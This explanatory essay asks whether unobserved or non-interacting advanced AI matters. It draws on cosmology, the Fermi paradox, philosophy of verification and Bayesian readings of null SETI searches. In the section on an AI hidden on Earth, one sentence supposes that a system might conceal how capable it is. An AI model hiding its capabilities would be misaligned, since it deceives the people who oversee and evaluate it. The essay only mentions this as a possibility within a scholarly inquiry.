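# Does an advanced AI that never interacts with us matter, and how should we reason about AI we cannot observe?

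## What would it mean for an advanced AI never to interact with us?

An advanced AI is an artificial system at least as capable as the best humans across most intellectual tasks. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human across nearly all of them, which is close to the working definition Fitch gave the philosopher Nick Bostrom in an interview in *Letter from Utopia*. Such a system would be a non-interacting intelligence if it existed somewhere but had no causal effect on human beings, now or later. The simplest question about it is whether its existence matters to us at all.

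An AI that never interacts with us raises two questions. If it exists, should that change anything we do or care about? And how likely is it to exist, given that nobody has observed one? *Living in the shadow of superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, combined the two. It raised the idea that we already live within the domain of some superintelligence, and asked what the possibilities were, what the probabilities were, and how they should affect our choices. One reader answered "Endless, negligible, and not at all." Another objected to the "not at all", and the objection has some merit, because a negligible probability doesn't settle whether the thing would matter. People insure against unlikely fires, and they ignore many things that certainly exist, such as any given rock in another galaxy.

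### Four cases

An AI could lie beyond the cosmological horizon. The universe is expanding at an accelerating rate, so light that sets out today from far enough away will never get here. The philosopher Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts that distance at 16.5 billion light-years, a light-year being the distance that light travels in a year. Nothing that an AI out there does from today onwards will ever reach Earth. (Whether anyone could have grounds for believing in it is a separate problem.)

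An AI could also be within reach and stay quiet, neither expanding nor visibly changing its surroundings. It might be near another star or much closer. *Technosignature Searches of Interstellar Objects* (2025) mentions "lurkers", hypothetical probes stationed in the Solar System that have not yet made contact. Quietness need not be deliberate. In *SETI's blind spot* (2026), the astronomer Garrett estimates that a civilisation whose technology doubles in less than a year might spend only about 20 years or less using methods that our instruments can detect.

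A stranger possibility is an AI that we can see but that never acts on us. Ord imagines a civilisation that spreads through distant galaxies and alters them enough to show up in sky surveys, but is so distant and slow that it never enters the region we could reach. Strictly speaking, it does affect us, since its light reaches our telescopes, but it belongs in this section because we receive only information from it.

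Finally, the AI could be hidden on Earth. A government or company might run a system it has not announced, or a system might conceal how capable it is. Because of these possibilities, some people have adapted the old question of why we see no aliens to ask why we see no advanced AIs. An AI on Earth would be the hardest to call non-interacting, because it would use electricity, computer chips and the working hours of whoever maintains it, even if the public didn't know the cause of these effects.

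Only the cosmological horizon guarantees that an AI will never interact with us. In the other cases, we can say only that it has not done so yet. A quiet AI may be waiting for something, its goals may change, or it may build successors with different goals. Even an expanding AI could be on its way here before we see any sign of it. Ord calculates that if a civilisation expands at half the speed of light, its frontier has already covered half the distance to Earth when its first light arrives here. As the speed of expansion approaches that of light, the time between our first seeing the civilisation and its arrival approaches zero. A civilisation that wanted to go unnoticed could also postpone all conspicuous activity in each galaxy it settled until the light from that activity could no longer get ahead of the frontier. Outsiders would then detect it only when it reached their own galaxy.

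### Two directions of causation

Over very large distances, an AI could affect us even if we could never affect it. We can see the early state of regions that now lie up to 46.4 billion light-years away, because their light set out long ago, but we can act only on what lies within 16.5 billion light-years. By Ord's count, we could ever affect fewer than 5% of the galaxies we can now observe.

For events from now on, the distance limit is the same in both directions. An exchange requires both a message and a reply, so its limit is half as large. The table uses Ord's distances and assumes that signals or travellers set out today at up to the speed of light.

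| Present distance of the AI, in billions of light-years | What can still happen |
|---|---|
| Under 8.2 | We can send it a message and receive an answer on Earth |
| 8.2 to 16.5 | Signals can cross in either direction, but no answer to our message can get back to Earth |
| 16.5 to 33 | No signal crosses the whole distance, though travellers from each side could meet in between |
| Over 33 | Nothing it does can affect anything that we could affect |

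The guarantee has exceptions. An AI 20 billion light-years away will never affect Earth, but it might meet our descendants if both travel. Its age matters too, because an AI that arose early in cosmic history may have sent probes towards us long ago. Ord calculates that contact is impossible only beyond 79.4 billion light-years if we allow for an AI that arose at any time and descendants who travel anywhere they can. Slower travel shrinks the reachable region, so a spacecraft that keeps to a tenth of light speed gets a tenth as far as light does.

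All of these distances also assume that the expansion of the universe will keep accelerating. The best measurements fit that assumption, but Ord notes that they don't yet rule out every alternative, and in some alternative models there is no finite limit on how many galaxies a traveller could reach. An AI is therefore "guaranteed never to interact" with us only if the best-supported cosmology is correct.

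We may still be able to affect an AI that never affects us. Television broadcasts leaving Earth today are heading for the edge of the region we can affect, although Ord expects them to be too faint and stretched to detect by the time they get there. If we could help or harm such an AI, the familiar ethical questions about how to treat others would still apply. If we can't affect it either, none of our choices makes its life better or worse, and any reason to take account of it must come from something other than our effect on it.

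Beliefs about an AI also have effects, which are easy to mistake for effects of the AI itself. In 1981, the US senator William Proxmire ended funding for the following year for NASA's programme to search for extraterrestrial intelligence. According to *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (Gray, 2016), Proxmire cited the physicist Frank Tipler and reasoned that beings able to signal between stars would also have learned to travel between them, and so would already be in our solar system. The belief that there are no extraterrestrials led to the loss of funding without any extraterrestrial doing anything, and it would have done so whether or not it was true.

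Seeing a civilisation that spans many galaxies would presumably affect us more than that. Ord expects it to inspire awe, humility and a new ambition to achieve our own ends on a cosmic scale. The civilisation would have caused those changes, because its light produced our belief in it. A superintelligence too far away for any signal to reach us could not cause our belief in this way. Someone persuaded by argument that it exists might live differently as a result, but they would have lived the same way if the argument had been wrong and nothing were there. Such an AI can change human conduct only through what people believe about it, so it matters a lot whether that belief is reasonable.

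### The silent sky

Most of the thinking about unobserved intelligence comes from SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Its central puzzle is the Fermi paradox, which is that intelligence could have arisen in a great many places, yet we see no sign of it. The paradox is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked "where is everybody?" over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950. Gray concludes from letters by the three colleagues at the table that Fermi was questioning whether anyone could travel between stars, not whether aliens exist. In 1975, Michael Hart published the first paper to argue that aliens do not exist because they are not here, and Tipler extended the argument in 1980.

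Gray also denies that there is a paradox. Hart's inference requires that interstellar travel is feasible, that the Galaxy would fill up quickly, that Earth would be among the places colonised, and that the colonies would last for many millions of years. Nobody knows whether all of this is true. A rejoinder, *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem* (2016), argues that the problem remains central to SETI whatever people call it. Gray seems right about the history and probably about the word "paradox", but the puzzle remains because people who try to explain the silence disagree about these same assumptions.

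Self-replicating probes make the puzzle harder. Such a probe flies to a star, mines local material and builds copies of itself, which travel to other stars and do the same. One launch by one civilisation could in principle be enough to spread them across the Galaxy. According to *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), the process continues only if the probes replicate faster than they fail. Tipler thought that machines of roughly human intelligence, using the rockets of his day, could explore or colonise the Galaxy in under 300 million years. A review by Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, cites estimates of 50 million to one billion years for exploring the galactic disk. The Milky Way is about 13 billion years old, so by any of these estimates there has been more than enough time for probes to explore it.

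The searchers look for technosignatures, which are remotely detectable signs of technology. The astronomer Jill Tarter introduced the word in 2007 for evidence of technology that detectably modifies its environment, according to *NASA and the Search for Technosignatures* (2018). Radio signals are the best-known candidates; *Signs and Signatures of Intelligence* (2026) also lists waste heat, pollutants in a planet's atmosphere and very large structures. A technosignature doesn't have to be an attempt to communicate. Vidal and colleagues point out that its makers may be long extinct, so it is evidence that somebody was there at some time, but not necessarily that anybody is there now.

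The economist Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, instead took the silence as evidence that at least one step from dead matter to a civilisation that spreads visibly through the universe must be far harder than it looks. He listed nine steps, starting with a suitable star system and passing through single cells, sex, multi-celled life and tool-using animals with big brains. Humanity is at the eighth step, and the ninth is the expansion. As far as anyone can see, nothing has completed all nine. The Great Filter is whatever makes this so hard. It may lie behind us, for instance in the origin of life, or ahead of us, in which case we still face most of the danger.

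### Why SETI writers expect machines

None of this vocabulary mentions AI, and in principle the missing aliens could be biological. Many SETI writers doubt that they are, mainly because of how old the aliens would be. The historian of science Steven Dick gives the full argument in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos* (Dick, 2003). Sun-like stars with rocky planets, he reasons, could have formed about 12.5 billion years ago. If intelligence then took five billion years to evolve, roughly as it did here, it first appeared some 7.5 billion years ago, and in our own galaxy four to five billion years ago. Dick also supposes that technological civilisations can last far longer than the century or so that ours has had radio, and that culture changes much faster than biology and eventually overtakes it. He attributes this to what he calls the Intelligence Principle, that a society will improve intelligence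 to the extent that it can. A civilisation that survives for more than about 1,000 years after inventing computers will then almost certainly have become a civilisation of machines. If the biological phase lasts a few thousand years and the machine phase up to billions, only about one civilisation in a million is biological at any given time.

The astrophysicists Martin Rees and Mario Livio reach a similar view in Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*. They argue that chemistry and metabolism limit the size and processing power of organic brains but do not limit computers in the same way. Machines also don't need liquid water or an atmosphere, so they could leave planets altogether. Life on different planets is unlikely to develop on the same schedule, so we would have very little chance of observing another intelligence in the short interval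 before its machines took over.

In one attempt to put numbers on this, *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (De Visscher, 2020) used the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the Galaxy by multiplying factors such as the rate of star formation, the share of habitable planets on which life appears and how long a civilisation lasts. De Visscher drew each factor at random from a wide range, in sets of 100,000 runs. In his base case, machine intelligence dominated the Milky Way in 48% of runs, biological intelligence dominated in 16%, and neither existed in 36%.

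Those percentages are weaker support than they seem. De Visscher counted a run as machine-dominated whenever it contained more than one detectable AI, however many biological civilisations it also contained, because he assumed machines spread faster. When he gave biological civilisations the same lifespans as machines, they were roughly 100 times more numerous than machines, yet machine-dominated runs still led biological ones by 48% to 29%. Much of that lead comes from the counting rule.

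The case then depends mostly on Dick's argument from age. Its weak point is the Intelligence Principle, which Dick extrapolates from trends on Earth while conceding that there is no widely accepted theory of how cultures evolve. A society might choose to stop improving its intelligence, or might not last long enough to become machine-based. Still, the conditional version of the argument is persuasive. If civilisations often survive for many thousands of years after their first computers, and if machines can match biological minds, then most old civilisations are probably machines, and questions about unseen aliens are largely questions about unseen AI.

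### How it could matter without contact

An AI that never interacts with us might still matter in four ways. Its existence, or the lack of any sign of it, could be evidence about our future and that of the AI we build. It could have welfare, so its life could go well or badly even if we never learn of it. If it reasons about decisions much as we do, its choices could be correlated with ours, which on some theories of rational choice would give us a reason to act differently. And it could affect how important humanity is, if that importance depends partly on our being the only minds, or the most capable ones, in the universe.

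## Can we have reason to believe in something we can never observe?

We can never confirm by observation that an AI exists beyond the cosmological horizon. Two people who disagree about whether one exists still seem to disagree about a matter of fact, even if they see and measure exactly the same things forever.

In the 1920s and 1930s, the philosophers of the Vienna Circle developed verificationism, a theory of meaning that seems to support this conclusion. According to the theory, the meaning of a sentence lies in how we would find out whether it is true. The encyclopedia essay *Meaning (Verification Theory)* quotes Rudolf Carnap, a member of the Circle, who held that a sentence has meaning only if it is possible to find this out.

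The answer then depends on what "possible" means. In *Meaning and verification*, Schlick, another member of the Circle, calls a test empirically possible if the laws of nature permit it, and logically possible if we can describe it without breaking the rules of our own language. He argues that only logical possibility matters for meaning. His example is the far side of the moon, which nobody had seen when he wrote. Statements about it would make sense even if physics ruled out the journey, because we can describe what someone standing there would see and touch. He even allows tests that would require light to travel faster than it does. We can likewise describe what a visitor to a galaxy beyond the horizon would find, so by Schlick's standard the claim that the galaxy contains an AI is meaningful.

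Some writers set a stricter standard. *Special theory of regularity* (2022) maintains that there is no science beyond the observable universe, because there are no data from there. The physicist Carroll (2018), in *Beyond Falsifiability*, rejects this way of drawing the line. He ranks theories by how far we could test them:

1. No conceivable test could count against the theory.
2. We can imagine a test but can never carry it out.
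3. The laws of physics permit a test, but it is hopelessly impractical.
4. We can test only some versions of the theory.
5. A definitive test is feasible.

Carroll thinks the important divide is between the first level and the rest, because a theory at any of the other levels might be true. A distant AI is at level 2. Carroll seems right about this, but a theory that might be true can still be very improbable, so we can't infer from the AI's level how probable it is.

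### Being real and having effects

Another way to dismiss the AI is to say that only things that do something are real. Colyvan (1998), in *Can the Eleatic Principle be Justified?*, describes the Eleatic Principle as a test that justifies belief only in entities that can bring about changes in the world. The principle is named after a visitor from the city of Elea in Plato's dialogue the *Sophist*. According to *What's Eleatic about the Eleatic Principle?*, the visitor's own version counts a thing as real if it can affect something or be affected.

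Philosophers mostly use this principle against abstract objects such as numbers. In *Relativity and the Causal Efficacy of Abstract Objects*, Juvshik defends the standard view that concrete things have a location in spacetime and can be causes, while abstract things have no location and cause nothing. An AI in a distant galaxy is concrete, since it runs on hardware, uses energy and warms its surroundings. The principle would exclude such an AI only if it required the AI's effects to reach us, and the usual versions don't require that.

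### The photon that leaves our reach

If the claim is meaningful and the AI could be real, we still need a reason to believe in it. *Cosmological Horizons* (Swinburne, 1966) describes two ways to reason about what lies beyond a cosmological horizon. We can use the laws of physics to work out how a galaxy we observe now will evolve after we lose sight of it. We can also use the cosmological principle, which holds that conditions beyond the horizon are broadly the same as those within it. Swinburne adds that it would be paradoxical to define the universe as whatever lies inside the horizon, since our reason for believing in the horizon comes from information about things outside it.

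In *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, the AI researcher Yudkowsky (2008) developed the argument from laws using a single photon, a particle of light. Suppose you send the photon into empty space, where it will hit nothing. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, the photon will eventually be too far away to ever affect you again, even indirectly. If it vanished at that moment, its disappearance would violate the conservation of energy, and the timing would depend on where you were.

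The evidence supports certain general laws, and those laws entail that the photon continues, so believing that it does requires no extra assumption. Yudkowsky calls something we believe in for this reason an implied invisible. An additional invisible needs its own assumption. An example would be a collision between the photon and a speck of dust on its way out, if you had no reason to believe it happened. He advises leaving the probability of such things where it was before any evidence came in, which is usually low but isn't zero.

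Yudkowsky argues that believing in billions of unseen galaxies is consistent with Occam's razor, the rule that we should not multiply entities unnecessarily. He uses Solomonoff induction, a mathematical version of the razor that measures a hypothesis by the length of the computer program needed to generate its predictions. Each extra bit halves the prior probability, so a 100-bit program starts with a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰. A program that describes how matter behaves doesn't get longer when there is more matter. It needs more memory and running time, but neither lowers its prior probability.

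A rule that photons vanish at the horizon does make the program longer. If the rule took 20 bits to write, the theory containing it would start out about a million times less probable than the theory without it. No later observation could change that ratio, because both theories predict the same observations. Carroll makes a similar point with a theory in which gravity follows Einstein's equations until the year 2100 and then becomes repulsive. This theory fits all the evidence so far as well as ordinary general relativity does, yet no sensible physicist thinks the two are equally likely.

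### Objections to the argument

One reader of Yudkowsky's post saw no point in arguing about whether anything exists beyond the reach of light, because the two of them expected exactly the same experiences either way. The premise is correct, but it doesn't follow that there is nothing to be right or wrong about. Another reader imagined a sealed box in which a machine tortures someone and then destroys all the evidence. Nobody outside will ever observe the difference between that box and an empty one, but most people would care a great deal which one existed. Yudkowsky's own example was a colony ship that can never report back.

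The objection is stronger as advice about what to think about. A third reader proposed ignoring any model of the world in which every action is equally reasonable, because such a model is useless even if true. If an AI beyond the horizon gave us no reason to act differently and no evidence about anything else, we could reasonably ignore it while admitting that it might exist.

One reader objected more radically that existence is a relation between things. On this view, the photon stops existing relative to Yudkowsky once it can no longer interact with him, and whether it exists relative to anything else is irrelevant. The same reader pointed out that conservation of energy is an empirical law, which we would have to give up if photons could vanish. That is true, so the law does not prove that the photon survives, but it is extremely well supported, and adding an exception at the horizon would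 make it longer.

The relational view has odd consequences. Our travellers might one day meet the travellers of an AI that can never affect Earth. That AI would exist for our travellers, and they exist for us, but the AI would not exist for us. A comment on the blog post *The causal criteria for being real* (2021) noticed this pattern. Beings on the other side of a horizon could also say that we don't exist, and *Falsifiability of Isolated Spacetime Regions* (2019) asks why one side should stop existing if neither is special. In *Concluding Perspective*, the astrophysicist Rees asks whether galaxies we will never see are any less real than galaxies whose light will reach us in a trillion years. If they were, whether a galaxy exists today could depend on how the universe expands in the distant future. These consequences don't make the relational view contradictory, but its supporters would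 still need a way to answer the original question of whether a region out of reach has minds in it.

The most useful objection concerns initial conditions. One reader argued that the positions of particles belong to the description as much as the laws do, since nobody can predict anything in particular from the equations alone. Yudkowsky's post partly allows for this, because it counts extra particles against a model if the model's predictions depend on exactly where they started. Extra galaxies therefore avoid this penalty only if simple starting conditions and general laws can produce them without anyone listing each one. An AI with a particular location and particular abilities does not avoid it, because someone has to specify that AI.

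Another reader added that a description of a very large universe must also specify where we are in it. Picking one region out of 10⁷⁸ takes about 259 bits, which would be a huge penalty. The reply was that the description needs only enough information to predict what we will observe next, not a unique address. That seems right if many regions look alike, but this condition makes it less certain that size adds no penalty than that the photon continues to exist.

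### The teapot and the dragon

Believing in some unobservable things doesn't commit us to believing in all of them. In 1952 Bertrand Russell imagined someone who claims that a china teapot orbits the Sun between Earth and Mars, too small for any telescope to show. Nobody can prove this person wrong, but that is no reason to agree. The claim is meaningful, since a spacecraft could run into the teapot, but it is improbable because nothing we know suggests that anybody put one there.

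Carl Sagan's dragon, from his 1995 book *The Demon-Haunted World*, has a different problem. A man says there is a dragon in his garage. When a visitor sees nothing, the man says the dragon is invisible. Flour on the floor won't show its footprints, he says, because the dragon floats. He adds that an infrared camera won't detect its fire, which gives off no heat, and that paint won't stick to it, because it has no body. Anyone could have tested his original claim, but it is now at Carroll's first level, because nothing distinguishes his garage from an empty one.

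We can't test for an AI beyond the cosmic horizon, just as we can't test for Carl Sagan's invisible dragon, but nobody invented the horizon to protect the AI from tests. Astronomers measured the expansion of the universe for other reasons, and a visitor to the AI's galaxy would find an ordinary machine with mass and heat. An AI near Earth could become like the dragon if its defenders answered every failed search by removing another property. If they suggest that it computes in dark matter, their claim still has some content, because dark matter has gravity. If they then say that the AI has no gravity either, very little of that content is left.

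### An AI somewhere and an AI nearby

Suppose the universe has N regions, each with the same small, independent chance p of producing an advanced AI. The chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, or roughly 1 − e⁻ᴺᵖ. This is above 99.99% if N times p is 10, but only about 1% if N times p is 0.01. In a finite universe, then, we can be nearly certain that such an AI exists only if the number of regions is several times larger than 1/p. In an infinite universe, any fixed chance above zero is enough.

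Earth gives us reason to think that p is above zero, since matter here followed ordinary laws and eventually became people who build AI, but it doesn't show how often this happens. *Emergence of life in an inflationary universe* (Totani, 2019) estimates how often one early step occurs, the random assembly of an RNA molecule long enough to copy itself. If the shortest such molecule has 40 units, then under the paper's baseline model life is expected to begin once among about 10³⁹ stars. The observable universe has about 10²² stars, so the expected number of origins within it is 10⁻¹⁷.

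Totani argues, however, that the whole universe probably contains more than 10¹⁰⁰ stars. At that size, his model predicts about 10⁶¹ origins of life, and some would lead to an advanced AI unless the chance per origin were below roughly one in 10⁶¹. Several of his inputs are guesses, and he puts their combined uncertainty at more than ten orders of magnitude, but that makes little difference to a number as large as 10⁶¹. The nearest other life would typically be several hundred thousand times as far away as the edge of the observable universe, so any AI it built would be out of contact with us. If the universe is that large, such an AI is an implied invisible.

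The same calculation does nothing for an AI near Earth. Adding stars elsewhere makes it more likely that an AI exists somewhere, but the chance for any given star stays the same, at about 10⁻³⁹ for the origin of life alone. A visitor could have come from another star, but the model expects almost no life anywhere in the observable universe. If life begins more easily than Totani assumes, a nearby AI becomes more plausible. Even then, nothing in the laws of physics implies that it would be undetectable, and that assumption has to be paid for separately. A specific undetectable AI near Earth is an additional invisible. (A probe that we could detect but haven't yet found is an ordinary hypothesis, which searches can test.)

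### How large is the universe?

Totani's estimate of 10¹⁰⁰ stars depends on inflation, the exponential expansion that most cosmologists think took place in the first fraction of a second. To explain why the observable universe looks so uniform, inflation must have stretched distances by a factor of at least about 10²⁶. If it had stopped at that minimum, the uniform region would now be about as large as the part we can see. If it lasted twice as long, the region would have about 10⁷⁸ times that volume. Totani thinks it would be a strange coincidence if inflation had stopped almost exactly at the minimum. This argument is reasonable, but it isn't a measurement, and the estimate depends heavily on it. If the first self-copying molecule needed 100 units, his model would require 10¹⁶⁷ stars, far more than even inflation of twice the minimum length would provide.

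We also don't know whether space is infinite. Even if it is flat, meaning that the ordinary geometry of straight lines and triangles holds over large distances, it could be finite. A flat space can join up with itself, like a video game in which a character who leaves on the right comes back on the left. People often assume that flat space must be infinite, but Copi, Mihaylov and colleagues (2026) call this kind of inference a misconception in *The Topology of the Universe*. Astronomers have searched the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light we can see, for signs that space joins up with itself, and have found no definitive evidence. But their searches exclude only some shapes and sizes of space and some positions of the observer.

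*The Universe Originating from an Empty Planck-Size Torus* (2026) proposes a finite universe that joins up with itself. In its main example, the universe is now 1.3 × 10²⁷ metres across, or about 137 billion light-years, compared with about 93 billion for the observable universe. If it has that length in all three directions, its volume is only about six times that of the part we can see. In Totani's 40-unit case, the chance of a separate origin of life anywhere else would then be less than one in 10¹⁶. Distant AI would therefore be extremely unlikely, rather than almost certain as it seemed before.

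Besides size, we must also assume that the chance of an AI is above zero in enough of the regions we can't see, which again depends on Swinburne's cosmological principle. *On Under-determination in Cosmology* (Butterfield, 2014) concludes that the principle works well within the observable universe but is very hard to justify for the whole universe. *The Universe Is Unknowable From Within It* (Manchak, 2025) explains a theorem that makes this difficulty precise. For almost any universe that general relativity allows, there is a different one that would give every observer in the first exactly the same evidence. Manchak borrows the cosmologist George Ellis's comparison to an ant on a Sahara dune that concludes the whole world is made of dunes.

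The theorem shows that observation alone can't settle the matter, but it doesn't show that every alternative is equally probable. A universe that changed abruptly just past our horizon would take a longer description, as would one in which a photon vanished there. This is a good reason to expect the universe to stay similar for some distance past the horizon, but a weaker reason to expect that throughout a volume 10⁷⁸ times as large. An AI could still exist even if only a small fraction of that volume resembled our own region. Our confidence that an AI exists beyond our reach shouldn't exceed our confidence that the universe is large enough, and similar enough to the part we see, to have produced one.

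## How much does finding nothing tell us?

We can search for an AI that is close enough to detect, which gives us a kind of evidence we could never have about one beyond the horizon. The first modern search for radio signals from other civilisations took place in 1960, and no search since has found one. What a failed search tells us depends on how likely it was to succeed. It is therefore too simple to conclude, as some people do, that nobody is there, or to reply, as others do, that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence.

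### The rule for a null result

Suppose you think there is a probability p that a certain place contains an AI, and then you search it. The detection probability, d, is the chance that your search would find the AI if it were there. Assume too that the search never gives a false alarm. You can then get a null result, meaning that you find nothing, in two ways. Either the AI is there and you miss it, which has probability p(1 − d), or there is no AI, which has probability 1 − p. These add up to 1 − pd. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, the chance that the AI is there after all is the first probability divided by the total:

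p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose we search 1,000 places, half of which contain an AI, so that p is 0.5. If d is 0.9, the search finds 450 of the 500 AIs and misses 50. It finds nothing in 550 places, and 50 of those, about 9%, contain an AI. If d is 0.01, the search finds only 5 AIs. It finds nothing in 995 places, and 495 of those contain an AI, so finding nothing lowers the probability that a place contains one from 50% to 49.7%. If d is zero, the probability stays at 50%.

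Finding nothing is evidence of absence to the extent that the search could have found something. Yudkowsky makes the same point in an essay on the website Read the Sequences, using gaps in the fossil record as an example. A missing fossil is very weak evidence that an animal never existed, but it is still evidence.

The rule is simpler in terms of odds: a null result multiplies the odds that the AI exists by 1 − d. If ten independent searches each had a 50% chance of detecting an existing AI and all found nothing, the odds would fall by a factor of about 1,000. But searches often share blind spots, so they are not independent. If there is only a 10% chance that an AI uses radio at all, even a perfect radio search has a detection probability of 0.1. Finding nothing would lower a probability of 50% to 47%, and repeating the search would not lower it further.

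In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer objects to the view that absence counts as evidence only when we strongly expected to find something. Scientists who study the distant past rarely expect to find much, yet they often argue from absence. Brewer defends this practice because it helps them investigate the further assumptions on which a hypothesis depends. This is a good objection to a view with a threshold, but the formula above has none, so even an unpromising search that finds nothing provides a little evidence.

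The chance that a search detects a signal depends on the signal's strength and frequency. *Narrowband Radio Technosignature Search toward 3I/ATLAS with FAST* (2026) reports a search for radio signals from a comet that came from outside the Solar System, using FAST, a giant radio telescope in China. The researchers started from a small prior probability that the comet carried a transmitter, and they made the detection probability depend on the transmitter's power. They had a 50% chance of noticing a signal that only just reached their detection threshold, and the chance fell towards zero for weaker signals. They also allowed for frequencies that their survey didn't cover. Finding nothing can therefore be strong evidence against a powerful transmitter but almost no evidence against a faint one.

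### A glass of seawater

In 2010, Jill Tarter and colleagues compared earlier radio searches to checking the ocean for fish by dipping in a drinking glass. *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030* (2019) gives the figures behind the comparison. If all the possible combinations of star, frequency, time and type of signal were the Earth's oceans, astronomers had sampled between 0.07 millilitres and 2,100 litres, with a geometric mean of 0.4 litres, or about a glass. The range is wide because nobody knows how long a transmitter lasts, and the estimate allows for anything from 100 years to 3 billion years.

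Wright, Kanodia and Lubar (2018), in *How Much SETI Has Been Done?*, redid the calculation with a different set of dimensions. They considered transmitters within about 33,000 light-years that were roughly as powerful as the radar of the former Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico, or more powerful. They also set ranges for the signal's frequency, bandwidth and repetition rate. The searches they added up covered about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ of this space, which is about the same fraction as a large hot tub of water (roughly 8,000 litres) is of the oceans.

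These fractions are not detection probabilities, because the chance of detecting a signal also depends on how common signals are. Finding no whales in a glass of seawater is almost no evidence that the sea has none, but finding no bacteria would be strong evidence, because if the sea contains bacteria, nearly every glass has some. Similarly, a small sample could be enough to rule out very common signals, but not rare ones. The fraction also depends on where you draw the boundaries of the search space. One of the searches that Wright and colleagues counted looked at 692 nearby stars and covered less than a millionth of a trillionth of the whole space they defined. Yet its coverage was complete for continuous, narrowband signals from those stars, within its frequency range and above about half of Arecibo's nominal power.

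Even so, the limits on weaker transmitters are very loose. Wright and colleagues calculate that the same search could not rule out one-megawatt transmitters spaced about 0.9 light-years apart throughout space and broadcasting in every direction. Haqq-Misra, Berea and colleagues concluded in *Searching for Technosignatures* (2019) that the null results up to then were only very modestly informative.

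Even loose limits are worth having. Wright and colleagues recall a reviewer who dismissed an early neutrino experiment as far too insensitive, joking that it was like standing on a mountain, reaching for the moon and concluding that the moon was more than eight feet away. They reply that prehistoric people probably did just that and learned something important about the sky.

The same reasoning applies to Hart and Tipler's argument that aliens would already be here if they existed. Vidal and colleagues agree that aliens have had ample time to visit, but they reject the conclusion that we are alone, because we have barely looked for probes or traces of past visits. Wright and colleagues add that humans can cross the Earth in days, yet most places on Earth show no obvious sign of us. Having more time makes a visit more plausible but doesn't improve our search for one. We can say with some confidence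 that no visitor has openly settled the Earth, because we could hardly have missed that.

### What recent radio searches add

Astronomers can now measure part of the detection probability instead of guessing it. *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches* (Margot, 2026) reports observations of 70,857 stars with the Green Bank Telescope in West Virginia. The team's software detected about 106 million narrow radio signals, all of which turned out to come from human technology. When the team tested the software by adding 10,000 artificial signals to the data, the software recovered 94% of them.

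They then simulated a widely used method that averages the data before searching it. A transmitter on a planet moves as the planet spins and orbits, so the frequency we receive drifts, and averaging smears out a drifting signal. The simulated method recovered 25% of signals at a moderate rate of drift and under 6% at the fastest rate. If a star had a 50% chance of hosting a fast-drifting transmitter that was otherwise detectable, finding nothing would reduce that chance to about 6% with the team's own method, but only to about 49% with the averaging method.

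Margot also explains how to turn a null result into a limit. If a fraction f of stars have a detectable transmitter, the chance of finding none around n stars is (1 − f)ⁿ, or roughly exp(−fn), which falls to 5% when fn is 3. So if a perfect search of n stars finds nothing, we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 3/n of all stars have such a transmitter. This is called the rule of three. An imperfect search needs a correction. For stars within 20,000 light-years, the team's limit is 0.0063%, or about one star in 16,000.

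That figure applies only to transmitters that point at Earth all the time and are more than 2,000 times as powerful as Arecibo's radar. If they pointed at us 1% of the time, the limit would be 100 times weaker. *The FAST-SETI Milky Way Globular Cluster Survey I* (2025), which covered several hundred thousand stars in five dense clusters, has a similar restriction. It found no bright, persistent beacons at the times it sampled.

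Both surveys looked for narrowband signals, which nature doesn't produce. Human transmitters increasingly spread their power over a wide range of frequencies, and a narrowband search would miss similar alien transmitters. *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars* (Croft, 2026) instead looked for broadband radio emission from stars within about 326 light-years. It found 51 convincing matches between the stars and a radio catalogue. All but one were known natural emitters, and the remaining radio source turned out not to be at the star.

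Stars produce broadband emission too, so at many of them Croft's broadband search could not have distinguished a moderately powerful transmitter from a flare. The search was also nowhere near sensitive enough to find a civilisation like ours. For a typical star, the faintest steady emission it could exclude was about a million times what the Earth leaks, and about a thousand times what Garrett expects from a civilisation that uses as much energy as its planet receives from its star.

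### Looking for waste heat

A civilisation or AI that never transmits anything still has to get rid of heat. If it surrounds a star with solar collectors, known as a Dyson sphere, the collectors absorb starlight and give off infrared radiation. Waste heat is therefore an especially relevant technosignature for machines that use a lot of energy but don't try to communicate.

*Project Hephaistos I* (Suazo and Zackrisson, 2022) used infrared data on about 270,000 stars within 326 light-years. It found that fewer than about one in 50,000 could have a Dyson sphere near room temperature that captures 90% of the star's light. For stars out to about 16,000 light-years, this upper limit is 40 times higher. Less complete spheres are harder to exclude because dust also glows in the infrared.

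A follow-up, *Project Hephaistos* (2024), searched about 5 million stars for partial Dyson spheres and found seven candidates, all small, dim stars with more infrared light than expected. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) gives reasons to suspect that distant, dusty galaxies lay behind them. Three candidates had radio sources nearby, and one estimate suggests that such galaxies are common enough to explain all seven. In *Project Hephaistos* (2026), Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues then examined two other candidates with the James Webb Space Telescope. In both cases, the extra infrared came from a galaxy about one arcsecond from the star on the sky, too close for the original telescope to separate them.

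These candidates show why we should be careful with the formula's assumption that there are no false alarms. A search with false alarms finds nothing only after somebody has explained them all, and the project hasn't yet explained every candidate. Given what happened to the first two, an unexplained candidate is much more likely to be another background galaxy than a Dyson sphere.

Astronomers have also looked for galaxies full of such collectors. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (2015) found no galaxy in its survey where more than 85% of the starlight was turned into waste heat. This is a weak limit, since a civilisation could use most of a galaxy's light and still fall below it.

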